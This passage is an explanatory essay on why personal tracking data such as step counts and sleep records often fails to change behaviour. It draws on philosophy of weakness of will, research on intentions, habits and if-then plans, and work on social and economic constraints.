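People may also treat a reassuring number as permission to take a risk. *The Use of Commercially Available Personal UV-meters Does Cause Less Safe Tanning Habits* (Carli et al., 2008) randomly assigned 91 volunteers aged 21 to 23 to two groups for a summer. Everyone kept a diary of the time they deliberately spent in the sun. One group also received a cheap meter showing the UV index, a measure of how strongly the sun's ultraviolet rays burn skin, so the trial came close to isolating the effect of the data.

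| On days in the sun | With a UV meter | Without a meter |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the sun | 228 minutes | 209 minutes |
| Wore a hat | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Wore sunglasses | 23.9% | 30.8% |
| Used sunscreen | 41.4% | 47.2% |
| Got sunburnt | 27.8% | 21.5% |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the trial contains less independent evidence than the number of days suggests, because each volunteer reported on many days. Seeing the data changed behaviour in the wrong direction. Similarly, some households use more electricity after learning that they use less than their neighbours.

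The volunteers may have responded sensibly to a faulty instrument. Their meters showed an average UV index of 5.6, while a professional instrument at the same latitude recorded 7.3. Someone who wanted a fixed dose of sun and trusted the meter would stay out about 30% longer (7.3 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 1.3), but the volunteers with meters stayed out only about 9% longer. Carli and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people saw a middling number and concluded that they did not yet need sunscreen. That would be a pass-mark error, which an accurate meter would not prevent. The trial cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it had no group with accurate meters.

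### Whether these decisions are irrational

In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer argues that behavioural economists tend to see biases even where there are none, and reports that a literature review found little evidence that the alleged biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness. In an earlier article (2015), he objects that many claims of irrationality rest on narrow standards of logic and a selective reading of the evidence.

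This objection partly weakens the claim that progress makes people slacken. Easing off after real progress is often sensible, because people have other goals and the next hour of study may be worth less than the last. Fishbach and Dhar's students seem to have followed this rule after a stranger's answer gave them a false impression of their progress. The UV-meter result may also come from applying a sensible rule to a misleading number. Someone who wants to prevent such mistakes should correct the number before trying to change how people respond to it.

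The objection is weaker against present bias. The gym members lost about $600 each, and explanations based on hidden benefits do not fit the way they renewed and cancelled. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, call models such as hyperbolic discounting, the family that includes the beta-delta model, almost surely wrong as descriptions of how people think. They may well be right, since people deciding whether to exercise don't multiply the future benefits by 0.6. But people could still make plans and reverse them in the way the model predicts without doing that calculation.

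Some of the evidence on how people manage their own present bias is weaker. A 2026 replication of *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* failed to reproduce the results of a well-known experiment on whether deadlines reduce procrastination. This casts doubt on deadlines as a remedy, but not on the finding that people put off tasks with immediate downsides.

Unmeasured effort could still explain why the office worker stays at home in the evenings. Perhaps she is more tired after dinner than she admits, and the effort of the walk is really 9. But if she had known that in the morning, she would not have planned to go. She might have misjudged her tiredness on the first evening, or even the tenth, but after twenty weeks she has had plenty of chances to learn. If she still plans tomorrow's walk as confidently as ever, tiredness explains why she stays at home but not why she keeps expecting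 to go.

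## From intention to action: weakness of will and habit

In the model of present bias, the office worker changes her mind when it is time to put her shoes on, because the walk no longer seems worth the effort. But people also fail to do things they still think best. Suppose she decides in the morning to walk after dinner. That evening she looks at her step count, still thinks a walk would be the best use of the next half-hour, and stays on the sofa. She has nothing left to learn or accept about her steps, and no second job or bad knee prevents her from going, so the failure is in the fourth link, between deciding and doing.

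### Whether people can act against their own judgement

Philosophers call weakness of will akrasia, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best overall. In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates denies that it happens. Most people, he says, think that pleasure, anger or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. He asks them to accept that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, so that heavy drinking, for example, is bad only because of the illness and poverty that follow. On this view, someone who drinks because he is "overcome by pleasure" is overcome by something good. This can only mean he accepts a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Nobody would do that knowingly, so he must have misjudged their sizes, just as people misjudge the size of distant objects. Socrates concludes that an "art of measurement" would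 save us from such mistakes.

This is an early version of the hope behind self-tracking. If Socrates is right, the office worker doesn't really agree with her data. She still overestimates the value of an evening's rest, and a better measurement would get her up. But his argument assumes that pleasure is the only good. If she also values health for its own sake, giving in to pleasure is no longer simply a mistake about quantities of one thing. The argument also assumes that people always pursue what they judge to be the greater good, which his opponents deny.

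The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes how the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Hare thought that anyone who sincerely says "I ought to walk" is telling herself to walk, and that accepting such an instruction means following it if one can. So someone who says this but stays at home either cannot go or doesn't mean what she says. She may mean only that doctors and app makers think she ought to walk. Some tracker owners surely mean it this way, and the data never gave them a reason they accepted. But J. L. Austin described a dinner guest who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one each. The guest is perfectly calm, so he isn't acting on an irresistible urge, yet he may still be going against principles he really holds.

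Aristotle objected that Socrates' view conflicts with experience, but he kept part of it. In *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics Book 7*, he says that people can have knowledge without using it, as when they are asleep or drunk. Strong desire puts them in a similar state, in which they may recite the right words as an actor would. He also separates general rules, such as the office worker's "on days below 6,000 steps I should go for a walk", from particular facts, such as that today is one of those days. If she has both in mind and nothing prevents her, Aristotle thinks she will walk at once. She fails when she lacks the fact or isn't using it, and acts instead on a different thought, that the sofa is comfortable.

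On Aristotle's view, a wristband can help the office worker because it supplies the particular fact, but she has to have that fact in mind at eight in the evening. If she studied the chart on Sunday and isn't thinking about it now, she has the knowledge but isn't using it. Aristotle also reports a puzzle about whether more persuasion could help, and quotes the proverb "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" Someone who stays at home because he thinks rest is best might change if he were convinced otherwise, but the office worker is already convinced and stays at home anyway.

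Donald Davidson's 1970 paper on the subject is the starting point for most later work. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, a handout for a course at MIT, sets out the three principles that Davidson wanted to reconcile:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the thing she wants more if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
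3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse, while believing they are free to do what is better.

Each is plausible, but together they look inconsistent. If judging the walk better makes the office worker want it more, and wanting it more makes her go, she can never stay at home against her judgement. Davidson resolves this by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. One is conditional, such as "given everything I have considered, walking is better." The other is a plain verdict, "walking is better", which Davidson equates with an intention. The second principle applies only to verdicts, while akratic people act against a conditional judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares them to Hercule Poirot when he sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it. The office worker accepts that walking is better given everything she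 has considered, but she bases her verdict only on the comfort of the sofa. She is irrational because she ignores reasons she accepts, but she doesn't contradict herself.

If Davidson is right, data can strengthen the case for walking without leading a person to conclude that walking would be best. A reading of 4,000 steps instead of 5,000 would be one more piece of evidence for someone who already has plenty. Michael Bratman objected that some people do reach such a conclusion and still don't act on it. His example is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says outright that it would be best to stop, but carries on drinking. Davidson has to say that Sam has not really reached that conclusion, which is hard to believe.

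Some philosophers doubt that akrasia is always irrational, because the judgement a person acts against may be wrong. Nomy Arpaly imagines Emily, who believes she should finish her chemistry doctorate and ignores her growing unhappiness. If Emily quits on impulse, she may be doing what she has most reason to do. A tracker could cause a similar mistake in judgement. It counts the office worker's steps but not her exhaustion, so she may give the steps too much weight when she judges that she ought to walk. Defenders of the traditional view reply that people who act against their own judgement still reason badly, since they are doing what they believe they shouldn't.

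### Agreeing is not the same as resolving

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, is not what people usually mean by weakness of will. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a man who is convinced that he should give up meat. If he admits that he has never intended to, he is akratic but not weak-willed. If he keeps vowing to stop and keeps giving in to steak, he is weak-willed. Holton defines a resolution as an intention that people form partly to protect themselves from desires they expect to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of those desires. Someone who resolves to run tomorrow and then breaks a leg is not weak-willed, and neither is someone who resolves to go two days without water to see what it is like and sensibly gives up after one.

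The office worker can agree with her data without resolving to act on it. Many people look at a chart, think they should do more and decide nothing. Holton would not call them weak-willed, and telling them to try harder would be the wrong advice, since they have not yet decided to try. But if the office worker resolved on Sunday to walk every evening, and on Tuesday felt the tiredness she had expected and stayed in, she was weak-willed.

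Holton's account also suggests how frequent data could do harm. A resolution works partly by closing a question, and a new step count each evening gives her a chance to reopen it ("4,800 isn't so bad for a Tuesday"). But Alison McIntyre argues that someone who gives in is usually more rational if she admits it than if she persuades herself that the walk wasn't worth taking. An accurate record makes that self-persuasion harder, even on evenings when it doesn't get her to walk.

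*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) criticises a later version of Holton's view, in which a resolution includes a second intention not to let temptation change one's mind. Temptation could weaken that second intention just as easily as the first. Holton has also revised his claim about how people ordinarily use the term "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and May report experiments suggesting that people apply it to a loose cluster of cases, which neither akrasia nor broken resolutions fully captures. The distinction between agreeing and resolving is useful however people use the term.

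### How large the gap is

Philosophical examples can at most show that people sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do. Psychologists have tried to measure how often this happens, usually by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. McDermott and colleagues (2016) cite an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour from Sheeran's 2002 review, so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, give a lower figure of 0.42 from 465 studies, or about 18% of the variation.

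These correlations make intentions look more powerful than they are, because people often intend to do what they already do. Someone who ran last month says she intends to run this month, and she runs. Once researchers allow for past behaviour, the correlation falls to 0.22, so intentions account for only about 5% of the remaining variation. This figure is more relevant to the office worker, who wants to do something new.

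A single correlation also doesn't show which way people depart from their intentions. Orbell and Sheeran (1998) therefore sorted people into four groups by whether they had intended to act and whether they did, as Prestwich and colleagues (2015) explain in *Implementation intentions*. The office worker is in the group that intended to act and didn't. On Sheeran's figures, roughly half of those who intend to do something end up in that group.

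Correlations cannot show what would happen if someone's intentions changed. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore combined 47 randomised experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Conner and Norman also summarise two later reviews, one of physical activity alone (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) and one of physical activity and healthy eating (McDermott and colleagues). The last column of the table converts the effects on behaviour into daily steps, again assuming that people's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500.

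| Review | Experiments | Effect on intentions | Effect on behaviour | Equivalent in daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 900 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 375 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 1,025 |

In all three reviews, behaviour changed less than intentions did. The treatments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most (a correlation of 0.57 in Webb and Sheeran's review), which supports the view that intentions help cause behaviour. But in the 15 experiments in their review that failed to strengthen intentions, behaviour still changed by 0.20. Perhaps the treatments made people more confident, or taught them something useful. If the successful treatments had the same other effects, stronger intentions may have contributed only about 0.16 of the 0.36 change in behaviour. This is a rough estimate,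 because the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways.

Webb and Sheeran deliberately chose experiments in which intentions had changed. A step count alone may change intentions far less, and the office worker has intended to walk more since January.

People sometimes fail to act on their intentions because the intentions fade or change first. Conner and Norman cite research in which stable intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 and unstable ones at only 0.27. Intentions also predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult or conflicts with other goals. None of this explains why someone with a stable intention to do something fairly easy, such as walking round the block, would sit down instead, but habit might.

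### How a habit forms

A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. Each time someone repeats an action in the same situation, the mental association between the two becomes a little stronger, until the situation alone produces the urge to act. The office worker puts her plate in the dishwasher, walks into the living room and sits down without considering a walk. She can still stop herself if she is alert and motivated then, but on most evenings she is thinking about something else.

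The best-known study of how long habits take to form is by Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010). They asked 96 volunteers to choose something healthy to eat, drink or do, and to do it every day after the same cue, such as breakfast, for 12 weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Among the people whose ratings followed this curve, the median time to come within 5% of the plateau was 66 days, although individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days. Missing a single day made little difference.

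A simple formula produces a curve like this. Suppose each repetition closes a fixed fraction *k* of the distance that remains between the habit's current strength and its maximum. After *n* repetitions, its strength as a share of the maximum is

1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

A habit reaches 95% of full strength after 66 repetitions if *k* is about 4.4%. At that rate, if the office worker walks after dinner every day for a fortnight, the new habit will reach 47%. The old one, after twenty weeks of evenings on the sofa, is above 99%. If she walks only three times a week, and each walk counts equally, she will need 22 weeks to reach 95%, and she will be practising the old habit on the other four evenings. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why a few good evenings after a shocking reading don't usually become a new routine.

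It also shows what is wrong with a weekly summary. Suppose the app sends one at nine on Monday morning, when the office worker is at her desk. She reads it and resolves to do better. But the cue for the old habit comes at half past seven every evening, when the summary is no longer in front of her. Aristotle would say that she then has the knowledge but isn't using it. A weekly average also doesn't show her which moment she needs to change. Data that arrived as she was closing the dishwasher would have a better chance of interrupting the habit, though she might soon learn to ignore them.

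### Stale popcorn and daily life

Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, list habit among the factors that affect whether people act on their intentions. They cite a study by David Neal and colleagues (2011), who gave cinemagoers free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they didn't like it. People without the habit ate less when it was stale. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a meeting room with music videos, people with a cinema popcorn habit also ate less of the stale popcorn. Habitual eaters in a cinema also ate less of it when the researchers asked them to use their non-dominant hand, which made eating less automatic.

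These people could taste that the popcorn was bad with every mouthful, and it is hard to think of quicker, clearer or more personal feedback. Yet in the usual setting, the taste barely affected how much they ate. Changing the room or the hand they ate with reduced how much they ate more than the bad taste did. However, the stakes were tiny, and someone absorbed in a film might eat stale popcorn without caring much.

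Other evidence that habits override people's goals is mixed. *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?* (Gardner et al., 2024) reports that laboratory animals commonly keep up a habit after it stops being useful to them, but that researchers have not reliably reproduced this in people in everyday settings. Some studies also suggest that newly formed habits weaken over time, so a good habit may be less permanent than people hope.

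*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent estimate of how much of daily life is habitual. It separates whether habit prompts someone to start an action from whether the person then carries it out automatically, which earlier estimates had combined. For example, finishing work might always prompt someone to go for a run, while the running itself still takes attention. Particle.news gives the main figures in *Nearly 90% of Daily Actions Are Performed Automatically, Study Finds*. The researchers prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing, and collected 3,755 reports. Habit triggered 65% of the reported actions, and people carried out 88% of all the reported actions automatically.

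Of all actions, 46% were both habitual and intended, so these numbers don't show that intentions hardly matter. If "habitual" here means triggered by habit, only about 19% of actions were triggered by habit without being intended, and many of those were probably harmless. Most habits therefore help people do what they already want to do. But the 19% could still include what the office worker does in the evening hour when they could walk instead. The figures also depend on people's own reports of how automatic their actions were, and people may not be good at judging what they do without thinking.

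Exercise was an exception. A co-author quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) says that habit often triggered exercise, but that people were less likely to carry it out purely on autopilot. So the office worker probably cannot make the whole walk effortless, but she can make a habit of starting it by putting on her shoes at the same point every evening.

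### If-then plans

The best-supported way to close the gap deliberately uses the same link between cue and response. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I intend to walk more", from an implementation intention, which specifies when, where and how to act in the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X". The office worker might plan, "If I have closed the dishwasher, then I will put on my walking shoes." Closing the dishwasher is currently her cue to go to the sofa, so she links that cue to a different response in advance.

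The plan should help because she has already picked out the moment to act, so she is more likely to notice it when it comes. She also doesn't have to decide again what to do, at a time of day when she decides badly. In this respect the plan is like a habit that she sets up in a minute instead of over 66 days. It fits Holton's account of resolutions too, since she settles the question before she is tempted. Holton notes in passing that resolutions without such plans are far less effective. However, a plan doesn't help someone who has no wish to walk.

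Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans improved goal achievement by a standardised effect of 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. The plans helped people get started and stay on task despite distractions. The effect is large for a plan only one sentence long, and exceeds the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran found for treatments that strengthened intentions.

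Later reviews also found benefits, but often smaller ones. Ariane Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2013) estimated an effect of 0.31 on physical activity immediately after the programmes and 0.24 at follow-up, equivalent to about 775 and 600 steps a day for people like the office worker. In a much larger review of 642 tests, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people used the if-then format, rehearsed the plan and were already strongly motivated.

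Effects are smaller in large field trials. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees of an American company reminders about free flu vaccinations at work. Of those who received an ordinary reminder, 33% got the vaccine. When the reminder also invited people to write down the date and time they would go, the figure was about 4 percentage points higher. Writing down only the date had no clear effect. These averages include people who never wanted the vaccine, whom a plan could not help. If 60% wanted it, the increase among them would be about 7 points, which is a good result for one line of a letter but would still leave much of the gap between intention and action.

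Vaccination takes one visit, but the office worker has to act every evening. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) tested whether planning helps with this kind of repeated behaviour among 877 members of a private gym. They asked a randomly chosen group to plan the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks. The plans had essentially no effect on how often people went. René Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) studied about a quarter of a million students on online courses and found that prompts to make plans increased activity in the first few weeks but not the share who finished.

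Plans may have done better in the earlier studies for several reasons. Many of those studies were small, and researchers often worked with people directly and checked that they had made a proper plan. Journals may also have been more willing to publish positive results. The gym members chose days and times, not a cue such as leaving the office, and "Tuesday at six" is easy to miss during a meeting. They had already joined a gym, so many may have had a routine that a plan could not improve. A fairer test for the office worker would use a cue that occurs every evening, remind her to rehearse the plan, and last longer than two weeks.

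Her data could help her write a better plan. An hourly chart might show that she walks a reasonable amount until half past seven and hardly at all afterwards, so she could use that time as the "if" in her plan. This would be more useful than her average, which she has known since January. She would still have to keep to the plan long enough to form a habit.

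## Limits set by time, money, place and other people

The office worker's plan to put on her walking shoes after closing the dishwasher helps only on evenings when she can leave the house. Suppose her father needs someone with him from six o'clock until he falls asleep. She may understand her data, accept it, decide to walk and plan exactly when, and still not go, because a constraint like this breaks the fifth link.

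### Capability, opportunity and motivation

*The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) sets out a model called COM-B, in which behaviour (B) needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity to do something, including the necessary knowledge and skills. Motivation covers every brain process that energises and directs behaviour, so it includes habits and emotions as well as plans. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. It can be physical, such as time, money and pavements, or social, such as what the people around them take for granted.

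The COM-B model has two very different sources. At a 1991 meeting, American behavioural theorists agreed that people will do something if they have the skills, a strong intention and no environmental constraint that makes it impossible. In American criminal cases, prosecutors often argue that a suspect had the means, a motive and the opportunity. Michie and colleagues took the similarity between the two sources as a reason for confidence, although categories this broad would fit almost any behaviour. The model is more useful as a checklist of what might be missing than as a theory that predicts what someone will do.

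In this model, information such as a step count can improve people's understanding and their reflective motivation, meaning their evaluations and plans, but opportunity changes only when their surroundings change. Michie and colleagues also regard reflective motivation as the one part of the model that behaviour can do without, since people do many things without planning them. Data therefore act mainly on the least essential part, though they may still be enough for someone who lacks only a reason to change.

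Researchers can overlook a constraint that everyone in a study shares. Michie and colleagues give the example of family doctors who seldom advise patients to stop smoking. In one study, the doctors who worried most about damaging their relationship with patients gave the least advice, so this worry looked like the cause. Lack of time could also hold doctors back, but because nearly all of them are short of time, it cannot explain why some give more advice than others.

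### A night worker's day

A hypothetical hospital cleaner with two young children has a wristband that shows she sleeps 4 hours 15 minutes a day and recommends seven hours. She works from ten at night until six in the morning while her mother stays with the children. She gets home, gives them breakfast, walks them to school and is in bed by 9.15, where she looks at her phone until 9.45. Around noon, daylight through thin curtains wakes her for half an hour. Her alarm goes off at 2.30 so that she can be at the school gate by three. The children are in bed by eight, and she washes up and packs lunches until she leaves for work.

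| What costs her sleep | Time lost | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at her phone in bed | 30 minutes | Data could persuade her to put it away |
| Daylight at noon | 30 minutes | Data could reveal the problem, but she also needs the money for a blind |
| Chores instead of a nap before work | 45 minutes | Data could give her a reason to nap, if the chores can wait |
| Collecting the children | 60 minutes | Someone else would have to bring them home at 3.30 |

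If she acted on everything the data could show her, she would sleep for six hours. The remaining hour of her shortfall depends on a neighbour, a different shift or an after-school club, so more data would not help her gain it. The wristband shows a single shortfall of 2 hours 45 minutes, without separating out the hour she cannot change by herself.

Step counts also don't show why a person moved so little. Malaikah notes that a day with few steps may reflect a lack of time, fatigue or a disrupted routine, and that none of the five wrist-worn devices in one study helped users identify what was stopping them. Xu and Arriaga (2025), in *Facilitating Individuals' Sensemaking about Sedentary Behavior via Contextualized Data*, note that playing a video game and working seated on an assembly line both produce low counts. They propose an app that would show steps alongside calendar events and let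 users mark which periods of sitting they could reduce. This would stop people from blaming themselves for sitting in meetings, but it would not reduce the time they have to spend there.

People also need certain capabilities to track themselves. Rudberg Selin and colleagues asked people with autism or ADHD to do so for a week or two and found that the task required steady routines and spare mental energy, which was unrealistic to expect of them. Someone who works nights and has small children may also have little routine or energy to spare.

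### Who benefits from digital programmes

If circumstances matter this much, the same programme should help people with more time and money more than people with less. *The effectiveness of digital interventions for increasing physical activity* (Western, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) combined 19 randomised trials of websites, apps, text messages and trackers, and separated participants by socioeconomic status, which most of the trials measured by education or income. The last column converts the effects into steps, assuming as before that people's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500.

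| Participants | Number | Effect on physical activity (95% confidence interval) | Equivalent in daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower status | 1,317 | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20) | 150 |
| Middle or higher status | 1,023 | 0.34 (0.22 to 0.45) | 850 |

The two effects differ by 0.28, with a confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.46 if the estimates are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the result for people of lower status does not rule out a small benefit of up to 500 steps.

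These programmes offered more than data. They used an average of seven behaviour change techniques each, but those that used more did not work better for either group. In a trial with equal numbers from both groups, the average effect would be about 0.20, which would not match the effect in either group. Western and colleagues suggest that well-off volunteers may account for much of the benefit reported in earlier reviews.

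The main weakness is missing data. Western and colleagues requested more information on 49 potentially relevant papers but did not get it for 30, because the researchers either could not supply it or did not reply. The trials also used different cutoffs between lower and higher status. The results do not establish that constraints caused the gap. Western and colleagues suggest that better-off people have more free time, more money and more supportive surroundings, but may also be better at finding and using health information online, which is a matter of capability. They could not check whether the two groups used the programmes equally.

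Later reviews make the evidence less clear. *Inequalities in Exclusively Mobile Interventions Targeting Weight‐Related Behaviors* (König, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) covers 88 observational studies, many of them about commercial apps and trackers. People with more education or income were usually more likely to start using these tools. Of 18 studies that looked at income and uptake, 15 found a difference. König and colleagues concluded that such differences did not extend to how well the tools worked, but only four studies compared effectiveness by income, and two of those found a difference. People who choose to download an app have probably found some time to use it, so observational studies may leave out those with the tightest constraints.

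Some programmes help people on low incomes. In *A Scoping Review of the Mechanisms Influencing Socioeconomic Disparities in Outcomes*, Mercer, Al‐Masri and colleagues (2026) describe a six-week coaching app in Greece and the Netherlands that increased activity regardless of socioeconomic status. They looked for explanations of unequal results in 24 studies, and 15 discussed people's surroundings and resources, including crime, traffic, missing pavements and slow phones. Only two of the 24 formally tested whether a proposed mechanism explained the difference in results. In one, stress explained part of the link between income and weight loss.

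Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors*, examined 41 reviews and found that few covered income, education or employment, so the effects of these interventions may be more unequal than the literature suggests. Sleep programmes might also help some groups more than others. *Digital health interventions for all* mentions a study in which an online treatment for insomnia helped White women but not Black women. We can't tell from that result whether working hours, housing or the treatment itself made the difference.

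### Whether poverty uses up attention

A shortage of money might also weaken the earlier links in the chain. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued in a 2013 book that people who are short of money keep thinking about it, even when they are doing something else, and have less attention left over. If so, the cleaner may fail to study her sleep chart because she is working out how to pay the rent.

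Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested whether money worries impair thinking. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine a financial problem, such as a car repair, and then gave them an IQ-style reasoning test and a test of self-control. When the repair cost $150, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did much worse, while the richer ones did as well as before. Problems unrelated to money that used the same numbers produced no such difference, so difficulty with large numbers was not the cause.

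The researchers then tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India, who receive their main income once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. On a ten-question reasoning test, the farmers averaged 4.35 correct answers before the harvest and 5.45 after it. The improvement was almost the same among farmers who had already finished harvesting at the first test and were waiting for their money, which suggests that tiredness from harvesting does not explain it.

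Other researchers soon challenged these results. According to the course notes *Scarcity*, Wicherts and Scholten argued in 2013 that the mall results depended on dividing shoppers into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes. Mani and colleagues recovered the effect by pooling three experiments. In 2018, a team led by Colin Camerer failed to reproduce an earlier scarcity experiment by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. Shah and colleagues then repeated all the experiments in the earlier paper. The one Camerer's team had tried failed again, but most of the others succeeded. *The duality of poverty*, a replication of the mall study with students in Colombia, found no effect on reasoning or self-control.

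*The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) combined the studies in which people's actual money changed. Harvest studies in Zambia and Uganda supported the theory and one in Brazil did not. Across 14 studies and about 30,000 people, having more money improved performance by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from 0 to 0.18. That is about one point on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points. The effects in the mall experiments, around 0.9 standard deviations, would be 13 or 14 points.

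The evidence was only 1.35 times as likely if money has an effect as if it has none, so it barely favours an effect. Studies that gave people unconditional cash favoured an effect by about eight to one, while studies that compared people before and after payday favoured no effect by more than five to one. Szecsi and colleagues found no clear support for one possible explanation, that payday changes little because people expect the money.

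Poorer people score lower on cognitive tests, on average, in studies that simply compare them with richer people. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, put the gap at 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations, and education accounted for about 60% of it. Those comparisons cannot show that a shortage of money caused the gap, because low scores can also lead to less schooling and lower pay.

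Money worries may therefore reduce attention a little, but the large effects that made the theory famous have not held up. The case for constraints doesn't depend on those effects, because the cleaner would lose an hour to the school run however clearly she was thinking.

### Laundry, heating and commuting

The discussion so far has treated constraints as obstacles that stop a person from doing what she would otherwise choose. Some sociologists think this description gives individuals too large a role. In *Beyond the ABC* (2010), Elizabeth Shove criticised climate policy for assuming that attitudes (A) drive behaviour (B), which people choose (C). She argued that this assumption places responsibility on individuals and draws attention away from how governments help to create the options people have.

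Shove starts from social practices, which are routines that many people share and that depend on equipment, know-how and common ideas of what is normal. Laundry, for example, needs a machine, some knowledge of fabrics and a shared belief about when a shirt is dirty. A hospital cleaner washes her uniform after every shift because her employer expects a clean one. Her landlord chose her boiler, and she drives to work because the buses stop before her shift begins. An app that reports her electricity use, heating and mileage presents all three as personal decisions.

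Yolande Strengers applied this view to feedback in *Designing eco-feedback systems for everyday life* (2011), based on interviews with Australian households that had displays showing their energy or water use. The designers had expected residents to act like managers, weighing the costs and benefits of each unit of energy or water. Residents thought instead about showering, washing clothes and keeping cool, and considered some of these activities non-negotiable. A display could prompt them to turn off a light, but seldom to question whether they needed a daily shower.

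In *Sustainably Unpersuaded* (2012), Hrönn Brynjarsdóttir and colleagues examined research from 2009 to 2011 on persuasive technology meant to make people live more sustainably. They argued that the designers had reduced sustainability to a quantity for individuals to minimise, such as kilowatt-hours. The designers had thereby decided for users what counted as good behaviour and left out whatever the sensor could not measure. An energy display, for example, makes a household look wasteful if it keeps the heating on for a sick child.

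In 2011, the psychologists Lorraine Whitmarsh, Saffron O'Neill and Irene Lorenzoni objected to Shove's portrayal of their field. They argued that psychologists also study habits, social norms and infrastructure, and that policymakers could combine the two approaches. Shove answered that the approaches start from incompatible ideas of what causes behaviour, so nobody can simply combine them.

The sociological view is better at explaining why nearly everyone in a country does laundry in much the same way than why neighbours differ. One family can keep its flat at 18 degrees while another keeps an identical flat at 23, so individuals have some room to choose. Households that receive energy feedback also save a little on average. The theory rarely predicts how much a practice will change, which makes it hard to test against rival theories. It does identify a real limit of feedback, which can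 show a household that it uses more than its neighbours but not that the whole street uses too much.

### Individuals or systems

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), by Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, contrasts policies that try to help individuals make better choices (the i-frame) with policies that change the system in which they choose (the s-frame), such as taxes and regulations. Chater and Loewenstein had both spent years promoting individual measures before they turned against much of that work. They argue that these measures usually have small effects, and that promoting them draws attention and political support away from measures that would achieve more. They also argue that companies with an interest in avoiding regulation encourage the individual view. Their best-known example is the oil company BP, which popularised the personal carbon footprint and gave the public a calculator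 to work out their own.

In 2011, Michie and colleagues criticised the British government for favouring nudges and neglecting most other ways to change behaviour.

The strongest evidence that individual measures displace larger ones comes from experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019). People were less likely to support a carbon tax when the researchers also offered them a nudge that enrolled households in green energy plans by default. The effect disappeared once people understood how little the nudge would achieve and thought of the tax as less costly. This suggests that false hope about small measures reduces support for larger ones, and that describing the small measures honestly would prevent much of this.

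Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, replied that governments can do both, and that a cheap measure with a modest benefit is still worth having. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) found that getting people to focus on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. System-wide changes also need voters' backing, and people who have tried to cycle to work may be the keenest supporters of a cycle lane.

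Much of the disagreement is about whether the two kinds of policy compete for the same money and attention, which probably varies from case to case. If the cleaner's hospital spends its only staff health budget on sleep trackers, it can't spend that money on better rotas. Managers have a reason to prefer trackers even if they help less, because they cost less and don't require the hospital to change its own arrangements. But if the tracker records show that everyone on a particular rota sleeps for under five hours, staff could use them to argue for changing that rota. Experiments on carbon taxes cannot show which of these outcomes is more common.

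### Telling a constraint from an excuse

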